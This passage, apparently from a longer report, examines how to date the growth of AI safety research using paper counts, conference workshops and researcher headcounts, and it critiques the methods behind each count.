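The wording of the queries explains part of this. The ethics query included "friendly AI", "superintelligence" together with "risk", and "existential risk" together with "AI", so some of the narrow-sense safety research appears under ethics. The policy query matched only "AI policy" and "AI governance", so it would miss an older paper on regulating AI that used neither phrase. The adversarial robustness query was "adversarial examples", meaning inputs that someone has altered to make a system fail. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, trace that concept to two papers published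 in 2014 and 2015, so a search for the phrase could hardly have found earlier growth.

The technical papers that Juric and colleagues found are also very different from the work at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most of them, and common keywords included fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. Reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift, three of the five topics in *Concrete Problems*, were only "emerging" in 2019. The growth since 2015 is therefore mostly in AI safety in the broad sense.

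ETO's counts, published in two reports, are much larger. *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315% over the period. *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% and an especially big jump in 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of all AI research. That figure is too rough to show small changes, but it suggests that safety research, broadly defined, grew largely because AI research did.

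The latest figures cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. American output grew by 66% over the period, and Chinese output, at 6,772 articles, grew by 365%.

Joining these releases into one series would be a mistake. The previous release attributed 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, to American organisations. The latest figure is lower, even though its period replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output was rising. Changes in the data almost certainly explain the fall. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information on authors' affiliations and a new classification of research fields. ETO has also lost access to some Chinese sources. It warns that its most recent two years may be incomplete, so a slowdown at the end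 of the series may not be real.

Another weakness of the classifier for dating the field's growth is that ETO trained it on labels produced by 83 rules of thumb, some of which used the year of publication. If those rules made a recent article more likely to count as safety research than an older one with similar content, part of the measured growth would come from the classifier.

### A bibliography compiled by hand

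At the other extreme, a hand-compiled bibliography covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Its compilers tried to include everything that organisations with a safety focus had written for formal publication from 2016 to 2020, and found about 360 items. Because thousands of papers are relevant to safety by accident, they excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written even without concern about transformative AI.

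This criterion fits the narrow sense well, but motives are hard to judge from a paper. One critic pointed out that the compilers had included AugMix, a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors, but left out an earlier paper by the same lead author that had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-authors. The compilers conceded that judging motives could favour known organisations. They added the missing paper, but thought they might later drop it as too near-term. A count like this partly measures the output of a fixed list of institutions, so it will miss growth elsewhere.

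The series also ends with a puzzling fall in technical papers from safety organisations, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. The total from all organisations fell much less, from 92 to 82, and blog posts rose from 125 to 161. Recent papers are harder to find because organisations have not yet listed them and review articles have not yet cited them, but the same difficulty should have affected papers on strategy and governance, which did not decline. The compilers also considered the pandemic and a move towards blogging, and found neither explanation convincing.

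Their dating rule can also change the counts for past years. They dated a preprint by its first appearance, then changed the date when the paper was formally published. The 2017 total could therefore drop years afterward as papers moved into 2019 or 2020, which would make growth look later than it was.

### Three conferences from 2019 to 2026

The count that best shows the recent growth of AI safety in the narrow sense covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Its compilers used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The last two columns of the table compare each year with the one before.

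| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share | Growth in safety papers | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | ×2.9 | ×2.1 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | ×1.2 | ×0.9 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | ×1.5 | ×1.4 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | ×2.1 | ×1.6 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | ×3.7 | ×2.7 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | ×2.0 | ×1.5 |
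| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | ×1.3 | ×1.4 |

Between 2019 and 2026 the number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999, a factor of 111. The number of safety papers equals the number of accepted papers times the safety share, so this factor is the product of two others. Accepted papers grew by a factor of 11,979 / 2,701, or about 4.4, and the share grew by a factor of about 25:

111 ≈ 4.4 × 25

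The increase in safety papers since 2019 came much more from safety's larger share of accepted papers than from the growth of the conferences. If safety had kept its 2019 share, the conferences of 2026 would have accepted about 40 safety papers. If the share had changed but the conferences had stayed at their 2019 size, they would have accepted about 225.

The factor of 4.4 is too low because the count came out before NeurIPS 2026. According to Silva's figures, NeurIPS accepted 5,286 main-track papers in 2025, more than either of the other two conferences. If it accepts as many in 2026, with the same safety share as the other two, the year's total will be about 1,440 safety papers and the overall factor about 160. The factor of 25 would not change. Between 2019 and 2025, which are both complete years, the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 83, the size of the conferences by a factor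 of 4.5, and the safety share by a factor of 18.

The starting count is less certain than the final one. If the expected number of safety papers in a year is nine, chance alone could easily make it five or fourteen, and misclassifying a few papers would matter as much. Measured from 2020, which had 26 papers, the share grew about twelvefold. It is therefore safer to say that the share grew roughly 12 to 25 times than that it grew 25 times.

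The sharpest well-supported jump came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers rose from 101 to 370. Chance cannot explain a rise that large, and conference growth accounts for only a factor of 1.3. The count also nearly tripled in 2020, but only from 9 to 26. From 2020 to 2022 the share of safety papers stayed between 0.7% and 1.0%, which is compatible with no change. It had probably begun to rise by 2023, when it reached 1.5%.

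Researchers submitted the 2024 papers between autumn 2023 and May 2024, about 10 to 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 papers included ICLR papers submitted two months before the release. So the 2024 jump reflects work done largely in 2023. The same burst of work may have produced ETO's 2023 jump, since ETO dates each article by the earliest year it can find, often that of the preprint.

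Silva's count shows the same jump. Among 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, including these three, Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023 and 4.0% in 2024. The match is reassuring, but less so than if the two counts were fully separate. Silva also used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into almost the same four classes, so both counts may contain the same errors.

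Silva checked the classifications with a model from a different family, Google's Gemma. The two models agreed on 98% of papers when judging whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, and on 85% when judging whether that concern was a main goal of the paper. But about 77% of papers passed the main-goal test, and two models that each passed 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time. One of the study's two authors then read the papers on which the models disagreed, but nobody checked those on which they agreed. Of 30 disagreements about whether to keep a paper, the author sided with the original model in only 12. In the other 18, the original model had kept a paper it should have dropped. A second, stricter stage of classification removed many such papers.

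Conference papers also have to pass review. If reviewers came to see safety as more respectable after 2022, the safety share of accepted papers would have risen even without an increase in the safety research submitted. Part of the apparent effort in these counts could therefore be attention from other machine-learning researchers. Separating the two would require the safety share of submissions as well as of accepted papers.

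Even a narrow definition lets in much work that has little to do with catastrophe. In the three-conference count, interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, control (keeping a possibly hostile AI from doing harm) and biological risk together account for 101. In Silva's count, these four topics account for 28 of 2,182 papers. For the three-conference count, the compilers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed about it.

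### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The same compilers searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then used a language model to confirm each match. They found confirmed matches in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve.

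Nine papers are too few to support a trend, but the totals for the whole period also suggest that the proportion of connected papers fell. About 600 of some 2,300 safety papers had a connection. Excluding 2026, the count is roughly 450 of 1,350, or a third. In 2026 the proportion was about a sixth, although the number of connected papers kept growing. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which would raise the 2026 figure only to 17% or 18%.

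This finding matters for the field-building account because most of the recent growth came from researchers with no visible connection to safety organisations or funders. Donors could still have contributed indirectly, for example by funding early research that university groups later took up, or a programme that an author attended years before. The list also mixes donors with companies. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, and much of that work needed no grant. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy is acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next largest.

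### Why the counts disagree

| Count | Selection | Years | Papers | When growth starts or speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Keywords, by topic | 1985–2019 | Over 3,000 | 2015; ethics 2003 and 2010; policy 2018 |
| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters in three areas | To about 2020 | 15,197 | Robustness: slowly from 2015, fast from 2017 |
| Transformative-AI bibliography | By hand, by motive | 2016–2020 | About 360 | No clear date |
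| Azmi and colleagues | Two phrases | 1995–June 2025 | 608 | 2020 |
| ETO | Classifier, broad definition | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 2023, in the previous release |
| Three-conference count | Language model, narrow definition | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 2023 to 2024 |
| Silva | Language model, narrow definition | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 2023 to 2024 |

The counts differ mostly because they define AI safety differently and draw on different bodies of papers. ETO's total is more than ninety times that of Azmi and colleagues, although it covers six years and theirs covers thirty. ETO includes papers on noisy images or biased lending whatever terms they use, while Azmi and colleagues counted only papers that used one of two phrases.

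Two counts with similar totals can contain different papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. They labelled 2,874 papers as purely about safety, which is close to Silva's total. When Silva matched the two datasets, only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety fell into Silva's safety class, while 31% went to reliability and 32% to general machine learning. For ethics papers the agreement was 81%. Much of the gap arises because Roytburg and Miller count robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety.

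The rules for what counts as safety can also change which topics seem largest in the field's early years. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. In Silva's count, interpretability made up more than half of the safety papers in 2020, because Silva classed the robustness of image classifiers as reliability rather than safety. Both counts still show the jump in 2024.

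Start dates also differ because each topic has its own history. Research on robustness grew after the discovery of adversarial examples, and papers on alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) multiplied as chatbots spread. A broad count combines these topics, so its start date is mostly that of whichever topic was largest at the time. For Juric and colleagues that was explainability, so their date of 2015 is weak evidence about when people began working to prevent catastrophe.

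### The gap from 2014 to 2016

The clearest series begins in 2019, too late to show how the field started. The 0.3% share that year could have followed a slow climb since 2014, a sudden rise in 2016 or no change at all. *Superintelligence* was already five years old and *Concrete Problems* three, so any effect they had on the first researchers had already happened. The jump in 2024 is evidence only about the second period.

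The counts that do reach back to 2014 mainly cover AI safety in the broad sense. Toner and Acharya used keywords to find 42 groups of papers linked by citations, then read titles and abstracts and kept the eight groups that seemed to contain enough safety research. The groups on robustness have almost no papers before 2014, grow slowly from about 2015 and grow rapidly from around 2017. The largest of these groups consists almost entirely of papers on adversarial examples, and the two papers that introduced that idea came out before *Concrete Problems*. This weakens the case that *Concrete Problems* triggered the growth, although the timing would fit. Grouping by citation may also make a topic's growth look more sudden than it was, because older work on the same problem is left out if later papers do not cite it.

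Extending the conference count to earlier years would not help much. If safety's share of papers at leading AI conferences had been 0.3% in 2014, as it was in 2019, about four of that year's 1,206 papers would have been on safety. With numbers that small, a rise from two papers one year to six the next could easily be chance. A count of main-conference papers would also miss much of the early work, which appeared in workshops, technical reports and blog posts.

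## Counting safety workshops at machine-learning conferences

A workshop is a meeting, usually lasting one day, held alongside a large conference. The conference supplies the room, but the workshop has its own organisers, speakers and call for papers. Under ICML's 2016 rules, the organisers controlled the format and content.

### How conferences choose workshops

A few researchers propose a workshop by sending the conference a short description of the topic, the likely speakers and the reason for meeting now. For its January 2015 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked for proposals of about two pages, with three or four organisers (Wong, 2014, *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*). Workshop chairs then choose among the proposals, usually with advice from reviewers. For ICML 2026, the two chairs did all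 the reviewing themselves, and they admit that some of their final choices reflected personal taste (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*).

A new subject can get a workshop well before it has many papers in the main programme. A main-conference paper needs finished results that satisfy its reviewers, but a workshop needs only a few organisers and chairs who find the topic timely. The rules also favour new topics. ICML's *Call for Workshops* for 2015 recommended the format for active research on new topics, and AAAI turned away topics that already had regular meetings. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues asked organisers to answer "Why now?" in every proposal.

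The deadline for proposals is the latest date on which the organisers could have decided to hold a workshop. The table lists this deadline for six conferences, including the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and NIPS (now NeurIPS).

| Conference | Proposals due | Decision | Workshops | Proposal to event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2015 | 1 June 2014 | 1 July 2014 | 25–26 January 2015 | 8 months |
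| ICML 2015 | 27 February 2015 | 20 March 2015 | 10–11 July 2015 | 4½ months |
| IJCAI 2016 | 3 November 2015 | – | 9–11 July 2016 | 8 months |
| ICML 2016 | 12 February 2016 | 18 March 2016 | 23–24 June 2016 | 4½ months |
| NIPS 2016 | 18 July 2016 | – | 9–10 December 2016 | 5 months |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 June 2026 | 11 July 2026 | 11–13 December 2026 | 6 months |

Subtracting four to eight months from a workshop's date gives the latest point at which its organizers probably decided to hold it. For main-conference papers, the correction is about a year and less exact.

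### The workshops from 2015 to 2026

The next table lists the main candidates. Dashes mark unknown details.

| Date | Workshop | Organisers | Sponsors | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2015 | AI and Ethics, AAAI | Walsh (editor of the papers) | – | 14 papers |
| 13 February 2016 | AI, Ethics and Society, AAAI | – | – | – |
| 23 June 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang, Critch, Taylor, Weller | None named in the call | – |
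| 9 December 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS | Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell, Weller, Duvenaud, Liang | Open Philanthropy, CSER, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 29 papers |
| 4 February 2017 | AI, Ethics and Society, San Francisco | – | – | – |
| 2017 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | Weller and others | – | – |
| 9 December 2017 | Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, Krueger, Dragan | – | – |
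| 27 January 2019 | SafeAI, AAAI | Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huang, Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen | – | 22 papers |
| 6 May 2019 | SafeML, ICLR | Krakovna and others | – | 35 papers, about 100 people |
| 11–12 August 2019 | AISafety, IJCAI | Espinoza, Yu and six others | CSER | – |
| 9 December 2022 | ML Safety, NeurIPS (online) | Hendrycks and others | – | – |
| 13–14 February 2023 | SafeAI, AAAI | – | – | 28 papers |
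| 14–15 December 2024 | Safe Generative AI; Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents; Red Teaming GenAI; Pluralistic Alignment; Interpretable AI; all NeurIPS | – | – | – |
| 2025 | Technical AI governance, ICML | – | Open Philanthropy | – |
| 10–11 July 2026 | Mechanistic Interpretability; Technical AI Governance Research; Pluralistic Alignment; Agents in the Wild; all ICML | – | – | – |
| 11–13 December 2026 | Agents in the Wild; Interpretability as a Science; Interpretability for Discovery; all NeurIPS | – | – | – |

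### Whether the first workshops followed the agendas

The AI and Ethics workshop took place a month after MIRI released its first agenda and three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference. But AAAI's deadline for proposals was 1 June 2014, before both and about a month before *Superintelligence* came out, so neither the agenda nor the book's publicity can have prompted the workshop.

It is doubtful, though, whether this was a safety workshop. *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*, an account by one of the speakers, describes one strand on how society can use AI ethically and another on how to make an AI system behave ethically. About five of the 14 papers dealt with safety in the narrow sense, judging by the titles in *AAAI Workshop*, an entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp. Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote MIRI's agenda, contributed one of these safety papers with two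 colleagues. It concerned corrigibility, the property of a system that does not resist correction by its programmers. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the Puerto Rico research priorities, contributed another. Papers were due on 14 October 2014, so people who wrote the agendas were presenting research on these problems before either agenda was public.

Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild has a better claim to be the first safety workshop at a machine-learning conference. Its organisers wanted to know how anyone can be confident that a system that has worked well will keep working well when its inputs are new or hostile. Steinhardt's call for papers, *CfP* (2016), gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples, but also mentioned keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run".

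The workshop's proposal was due on 12 February 2016, four months before *Concrete Problems* appeared and a month before AlphaGo's victory, so neither can have prompted the workshop. The workshop met on 23 June, two days after *Concrete Problems*, so comparing only those dates would make the agenda seem to come first. The proposal deadline came more than a year after MIRI's first agenda and the open letter, and 19 months after *Superintelligence*. This order fits the attention account, but it also fits the view that the earlier agendas had begun to have an effect.

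Three of the six organisers co-wrote agendas that same year. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI and co-wrote its second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). A small group of people was working on both the workshop and the agendas at about the same time, so it is misleading to treat the workshop as the machine-learning field's response to an agenda.

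The second edition, at NIPS that December, could have been such a response, because proposals were due four weeks after *Concrete Problems* came out. Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016) added a section on value learning, or how a system can learn what people want. But Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on that subject, had joined the organisers, so the new section need not have come from an agenda. The December call also named three sponsors, while the June call named none. This is evidence against the idea that money came first, but only slight evidence, because MIRI, which was funded by donations, employed two of the original organisers.

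Steinhardt and Hadfield-Menell stayed with the project. Weller copied both of them into the call for a third edition (*CfP*, 2017), and *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues) lists both as organisers. David Krueger, another organiser of that workshop, later wrote ARCHES with Critch. The four workshops between June 2016 and December 2017 are therefore closer to one repeated signal than to four independent ones.

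The same caution applies to 2019, because *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) shares four editors with *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019), the volume from IJCAI that August. These editors did not write the 2014–2016 agendas, so the workshops do suggest that the subject had reached a second group of organisers. That group still had links to the safety institutes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was at Cambridge and on CSER's team, and another of the IJCAI editors worked at the Future of Life Institute.

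Dan Hendrycks, who posts as Dan H, co-wrote the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, the year before he announced the ML Safety Workshop. The announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, describes the workshop as the first at a top machine-learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. By that standard, a count of workshops would start in 2022, six years later than a count that includes Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. The workshop also shows the lag between announcement and event, since it took place nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT but Hendrycks had announced it in July.

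### Why a count of workshops can mislead

The number of rooms limits the number of workshops. ICLR accepted 40 workshops for 2025, twice as many as the year before, because its venue in Singapore had space for them. It accepted 40 again for 2026, although proposals had risen from 122 to 151. If safety had kept a constant share of the programme, the number of safety workshops would have doubled in 2025 and stayed the same in 2026. SafeML could not have appeared at ICLR before 2019, which was the first year the conference had workshops on particular topics, according to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019).

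Dividing the number of safety workshops by the total number accepted corrects for how many rooms a conference has, but not for the chairs' preference for variety. A subject that attracts ten times as many proposals as before may gain hardly any workshops. Zamzmi and colleagues say that when several strong proposals cover similar ground, they might accept one or two. At ICML 2026, 60 of the 247 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in their titles, and the chairs accepted only a handful.

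The lists in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) and NeurIPS (2026) suggest that this has happened to safety.

| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Titles with "safe" or "safety" | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 1 | 1.6% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 2 | 3.6% |
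| NeurIPS 2026 | 477 | 102 | 2 | 2.0% |

Over the same four years, safety's share of main-conference papers rose from 1.0% to 8.3%. The workshop counts are too small to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a comparable rise. Workshop counts may reflect early interest in a subject but not its later growth.

Counting by title is also unreliable. A search for "safety" would miss all four workshops that Steinhardt helped to organise in 2016 and 2017, because their titles used "reliable" and "aligned". It would also pick up the 2026 NeurIPS workshop on child safety, a different subject. Organisers can also add the word to an existing series. The 2024 NeurIPS workshop "Compositional Learning: Perspectives, Methods, and Paths Forward" appears to have a successor at ICML 2026 with the subtitle "Safety, Interpretability, and Agents".

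A subject can even drop out of a workshop count because it has grown large enough for its own conference. The AI and Ethics workshop had a second edition, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) advertised, and a third in 2017. Then ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) announced a full conference on AI, ethics and society for February 2018.

Some meetings are not counted because they are outside a conference's programme. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* ran for three weeks in 2016 and ended just before ICML. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $166,500 for a two-day alignment workshop before NeurIPS, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that funds its grants.

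Safety funders also pay for workshops inside the programme, usually in much smaller amounts. Open Philanthropy contributed $6,771 to a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security, and Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) records $12,545 for the ICML workshop on technical AI governance. Such funding may help a proposal get accepted, although it does not buy a place. In 2016 NIPS did not pay for speakers' travel and gave preference to proposals with more confirmed speakers. CSER, which co-sponsored the December 2016 workshop, describes these events as a way to embed safety in the wider field. These workshops show that safety organisations wanted attention from machine-learning researchers, but judging whether they got it requires knowing who attended and who submitted papers.

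The broad definition adds more workshops, some of which had little connection with the agendas. NIPS (2016) hosted one on interpretable machine learning on the same day as the second Reliable Machine Learning workshop. ICML (2019) had one on security and privacy, with Steinhardt and Percy Liang among its organisers. Knowing who organised a workshop is not enough to decide which definition it fits. After NIPS 2017, Krakovna wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017) that near-term safety was now mainstream and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". A broad count for that year would mostly record near-term safety.

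### Counting submissions

Paper submissions are a better measure than workshops because room space and the chairs' preferences don't limit them. Six people can organise a workshop that interests no one else, but they can't make other researchers write papers for it. Each submission also reflects a small amount of effort, and sorting submissions by topic avoids relying on the workshop's title.

The count for SafeML depends heavily on how its papers are sorted. The organisers wanted to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together, and divided the talks equally between specifying what a system should do, making it robust, and monitoring it. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were about adversarial examples and only five about long-term safety or value alignment. One of the five described a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee and could make the task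 easier by waking the owner early. Krakovna attributes the imbalance to the submissions, since half of the near-term ones were about adversarial examples. Still, five long-term papers at one workshop is a fair number compared with the nine safety papers in the main programmes of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS that year, which supports the idea that subjects appear early at workshops.

A workshop that keeps its name and scope for several years gives the cleanest comparison. SafeAI received 44 submissions for its February 2021 edition and 48 for February 2023. If its timetable resembled AAAI's in 2014, authors submitted the 2023 papers before ChatGPT came out. The 9% increase over two years gives no sign of rapid growth before ChatGPT, although authors may have had more safety workshops to choose from by 2023.

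Prizes can also distort submissions. The 2022 ML Safety Workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk. Some authors may have added such an explanation to research they would have done anyway.

Few workshops have published their submission figures, but better data probably exist. Zamzmi and colleagues require anyone proposing a repeat workshop to report how many submissions, accepted papers and attendees it had before. With those reports and the topics of rejected proposals, an analyst could measure demand for safety workshops directly.

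## Counting researchers and money

The number of AI safety researchers and their funding should start to grow before papers and workshop submissions do, since researchers have to be paid before they can write much. Headcounts and budgets could therefore date the growth of effort more closely. But nobody kept a yearly register of AI safety researchers in the 2010s, so the headcounts for those years are reconstructions. The best-known one nearly doubles in 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* appeared, but almost all of that increase comes from the method of reconstruction.

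### Building a headcount from a list of organisations

Analysts usually count researchers in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one FTE. To estimate the size of the field, an analyst lists the organisations that work on AI safety, estimates the FTEs at each and adds them up.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 technical groups, from Google DeepMind to one-person projects. McAleese looked at each group's team page, LinkedIn and research output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess of its size. The groups active in 2025 had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in total. He had estimated about 300 in a similar exercise in 2022, so the total doubled in three years, growing 26% a year. He reports a lower growth rate, 21%, because he fitted an exponential curve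 to reconstructed figures for 2010 to 2025.

His estimate for non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy, rose from 100 FTEs in 2022 to 500 in 2025. Much of this increase may come from his listing more groups. The groups in his 2025 table that already existed in 2022 account for 294 FTEs, so either they nearly tripled in size or he left many of them out of the 2022 count. Some of the groups also work mainly on AI safety in the broad sense. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs in the table, thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of transformative AI.

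McAleese's count also misses some researchers. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley counted about 18 technical FTEs there, compared with McAleese's 10, and pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. About five in six of the safety papers in the 2026 conference data had no visible connection to safety organisations or funders, which supports this objection. McAleese accepts that he estimated how many people work at safety organisations and used that as a proxy for the size of the field.

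Information for 2026 is better on how many people are trying to enter the field than on how many work in it. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to complete training fellowships in technical safety that year, about twice McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100 FTEs. Some will attend more than one fellowship, and others will leave the field or fail to find a job in it, so adding them to the 2025 total would greatly overstate the field's growth.

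### Working backwards from 2025

A back-cast estimates past values from present data and an assumption about how they grew. In his back-cast, McAleese assumed that every organisation had as many staff in each year since its founding as it had in 2025. DeepMind, founded in 2010, has 30 safety FTEs in his table, so it adds 30 to the total for every year from 2010 onwards.

In his 2022 analysis he had assumed that each group began with one person and grew in a straight line. A group founded in year *f* that has *N* FTEs in 2025 then had this many in year *t*:

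1 + (*N* − 1) × (*t* − *f*) / (2025 − *f*)

Assuming straight-line growth, DeepMind had 1 + 29 × 5/15, or about 11, FTEs in 2015 instead of 30. The next table applies both assumptions to the same 2025 list. For the three groups that had closed, straight-line growth reaches full size in the year they closed.

| Year | FTEs if each group always had its 2025 size | Growth | FTEs if each group grew in a straight line | Growth |
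|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 56 | – | 22 | – |
| 2015 | 56 | 0% | 25 | 14% |
| 2016 | 108 | 93% | 34 | 32% |
| 2017 | 110 | 2% | 43 | 28% |
| 2018 | 134 | 22% | 53 | 24% |
| 2019 | 134 | 0% | 65 | 22% |
| 2020 | 154 | 15% | 80 | 23% |
| 2021 | 264 | 71% | 104 | 30% |
| 2022 | 386 | 46% | 158 | 52% |
| 2023 | 522 | 35% | 245 | 55% |

If each group's size is held constant over time, the technical field does not grow in 2015 and nearly doubles in 2016. The whole increase of 52 FTEs comes from five groups that McAleese dates to 2016: OpenAI and a Cambridge group led by David Krueger (15 each), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (10), Jacob Steinhardt's group (9) and Owain Evans's Truthful AI (3). Each is counted in 2016 with the staff it had nine years later, so the jump does not show that *Concrete Problems* set off a rush of researchers. If each starts with one person instead, the five add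 5 FTEs and the older groups add about 3.

Most of the founding dates are also wrong. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* mentions that Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015. In 2016, Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford and Krueger was one in Montreal, and neither led a research group until years later. Evans was at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the table lists separately. Moving OpenAI to 2015 and the other three groups to later years changes the constant-size figures to 71 for 2015 and 81 for 2016. The near-doubling becomes a 14% increase, even with the growth assumption unchanged.

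One reader of McAleese's analysis, who was around in 2015, guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI at the time. McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high and cited DeepMind as an example of why. The straight-line figure of 25 fits the reader's guess.

Farquhar's 2017 article for AI Impacts has figures for the end of 2016 that do not depend on a back-cast. MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows. DeepMind had three or four FTEs, most of whom had only just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had between half an FTE and one and a half. These add up to about a dozen people. For MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI alone, the constant-size method gives 55, and even the straight-line method gives about 21. Most of the remaining error comes from DeepMind, because both methods date its safety team from 2010, when the company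 was founded.

A back-cast can also miss people. Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, many of them university projects with small grants. McAleese's technical list has ten groups from that year or earlier. An analyst who makes a list in 2025 will find organisations that survived but overlook a two-year project that ended in 2018. These omissions make the early field look smaller, which counteracts the error from assuming constant sizes by an unknown amount.

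Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 he estimated that the technical field had fewer than 50 researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was above 100. The reader suggested that with each update McAleese finds people who have been working on safety for years, so his 2025 total may also be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and had also stopped assuming that each organisation grew linearly, instead treating its size as constant. The second change probably matters more for 2016, since it more than triples that year's figure even with the same list of organisations.

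McAleese counted about 300 technical FTEs in 2022. For the same year, the 2025 list gives 386 assuming constant group sizes and 158 assuming straight-line growth. The first estimate is too high and the second much too low, perhaps because many safety groups hire quickly after they start and then level off. The later sharp rise comes in 2021 with constant sizes and in 2022 with straight-line growth, while McAleese sees rapid growth from around 2020. The date is uncertain by at least a year or two. Under both assumptions, the field was growing faster before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, as Krueger remembers.

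### Safety staff inside AI companies

Lists of organisations are least reliable for large companies, where a safety researcher may have the same job title as everyone else. McAleese counted 30 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. He included teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, estimated their size partly from published research, and said he might have undercounted. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

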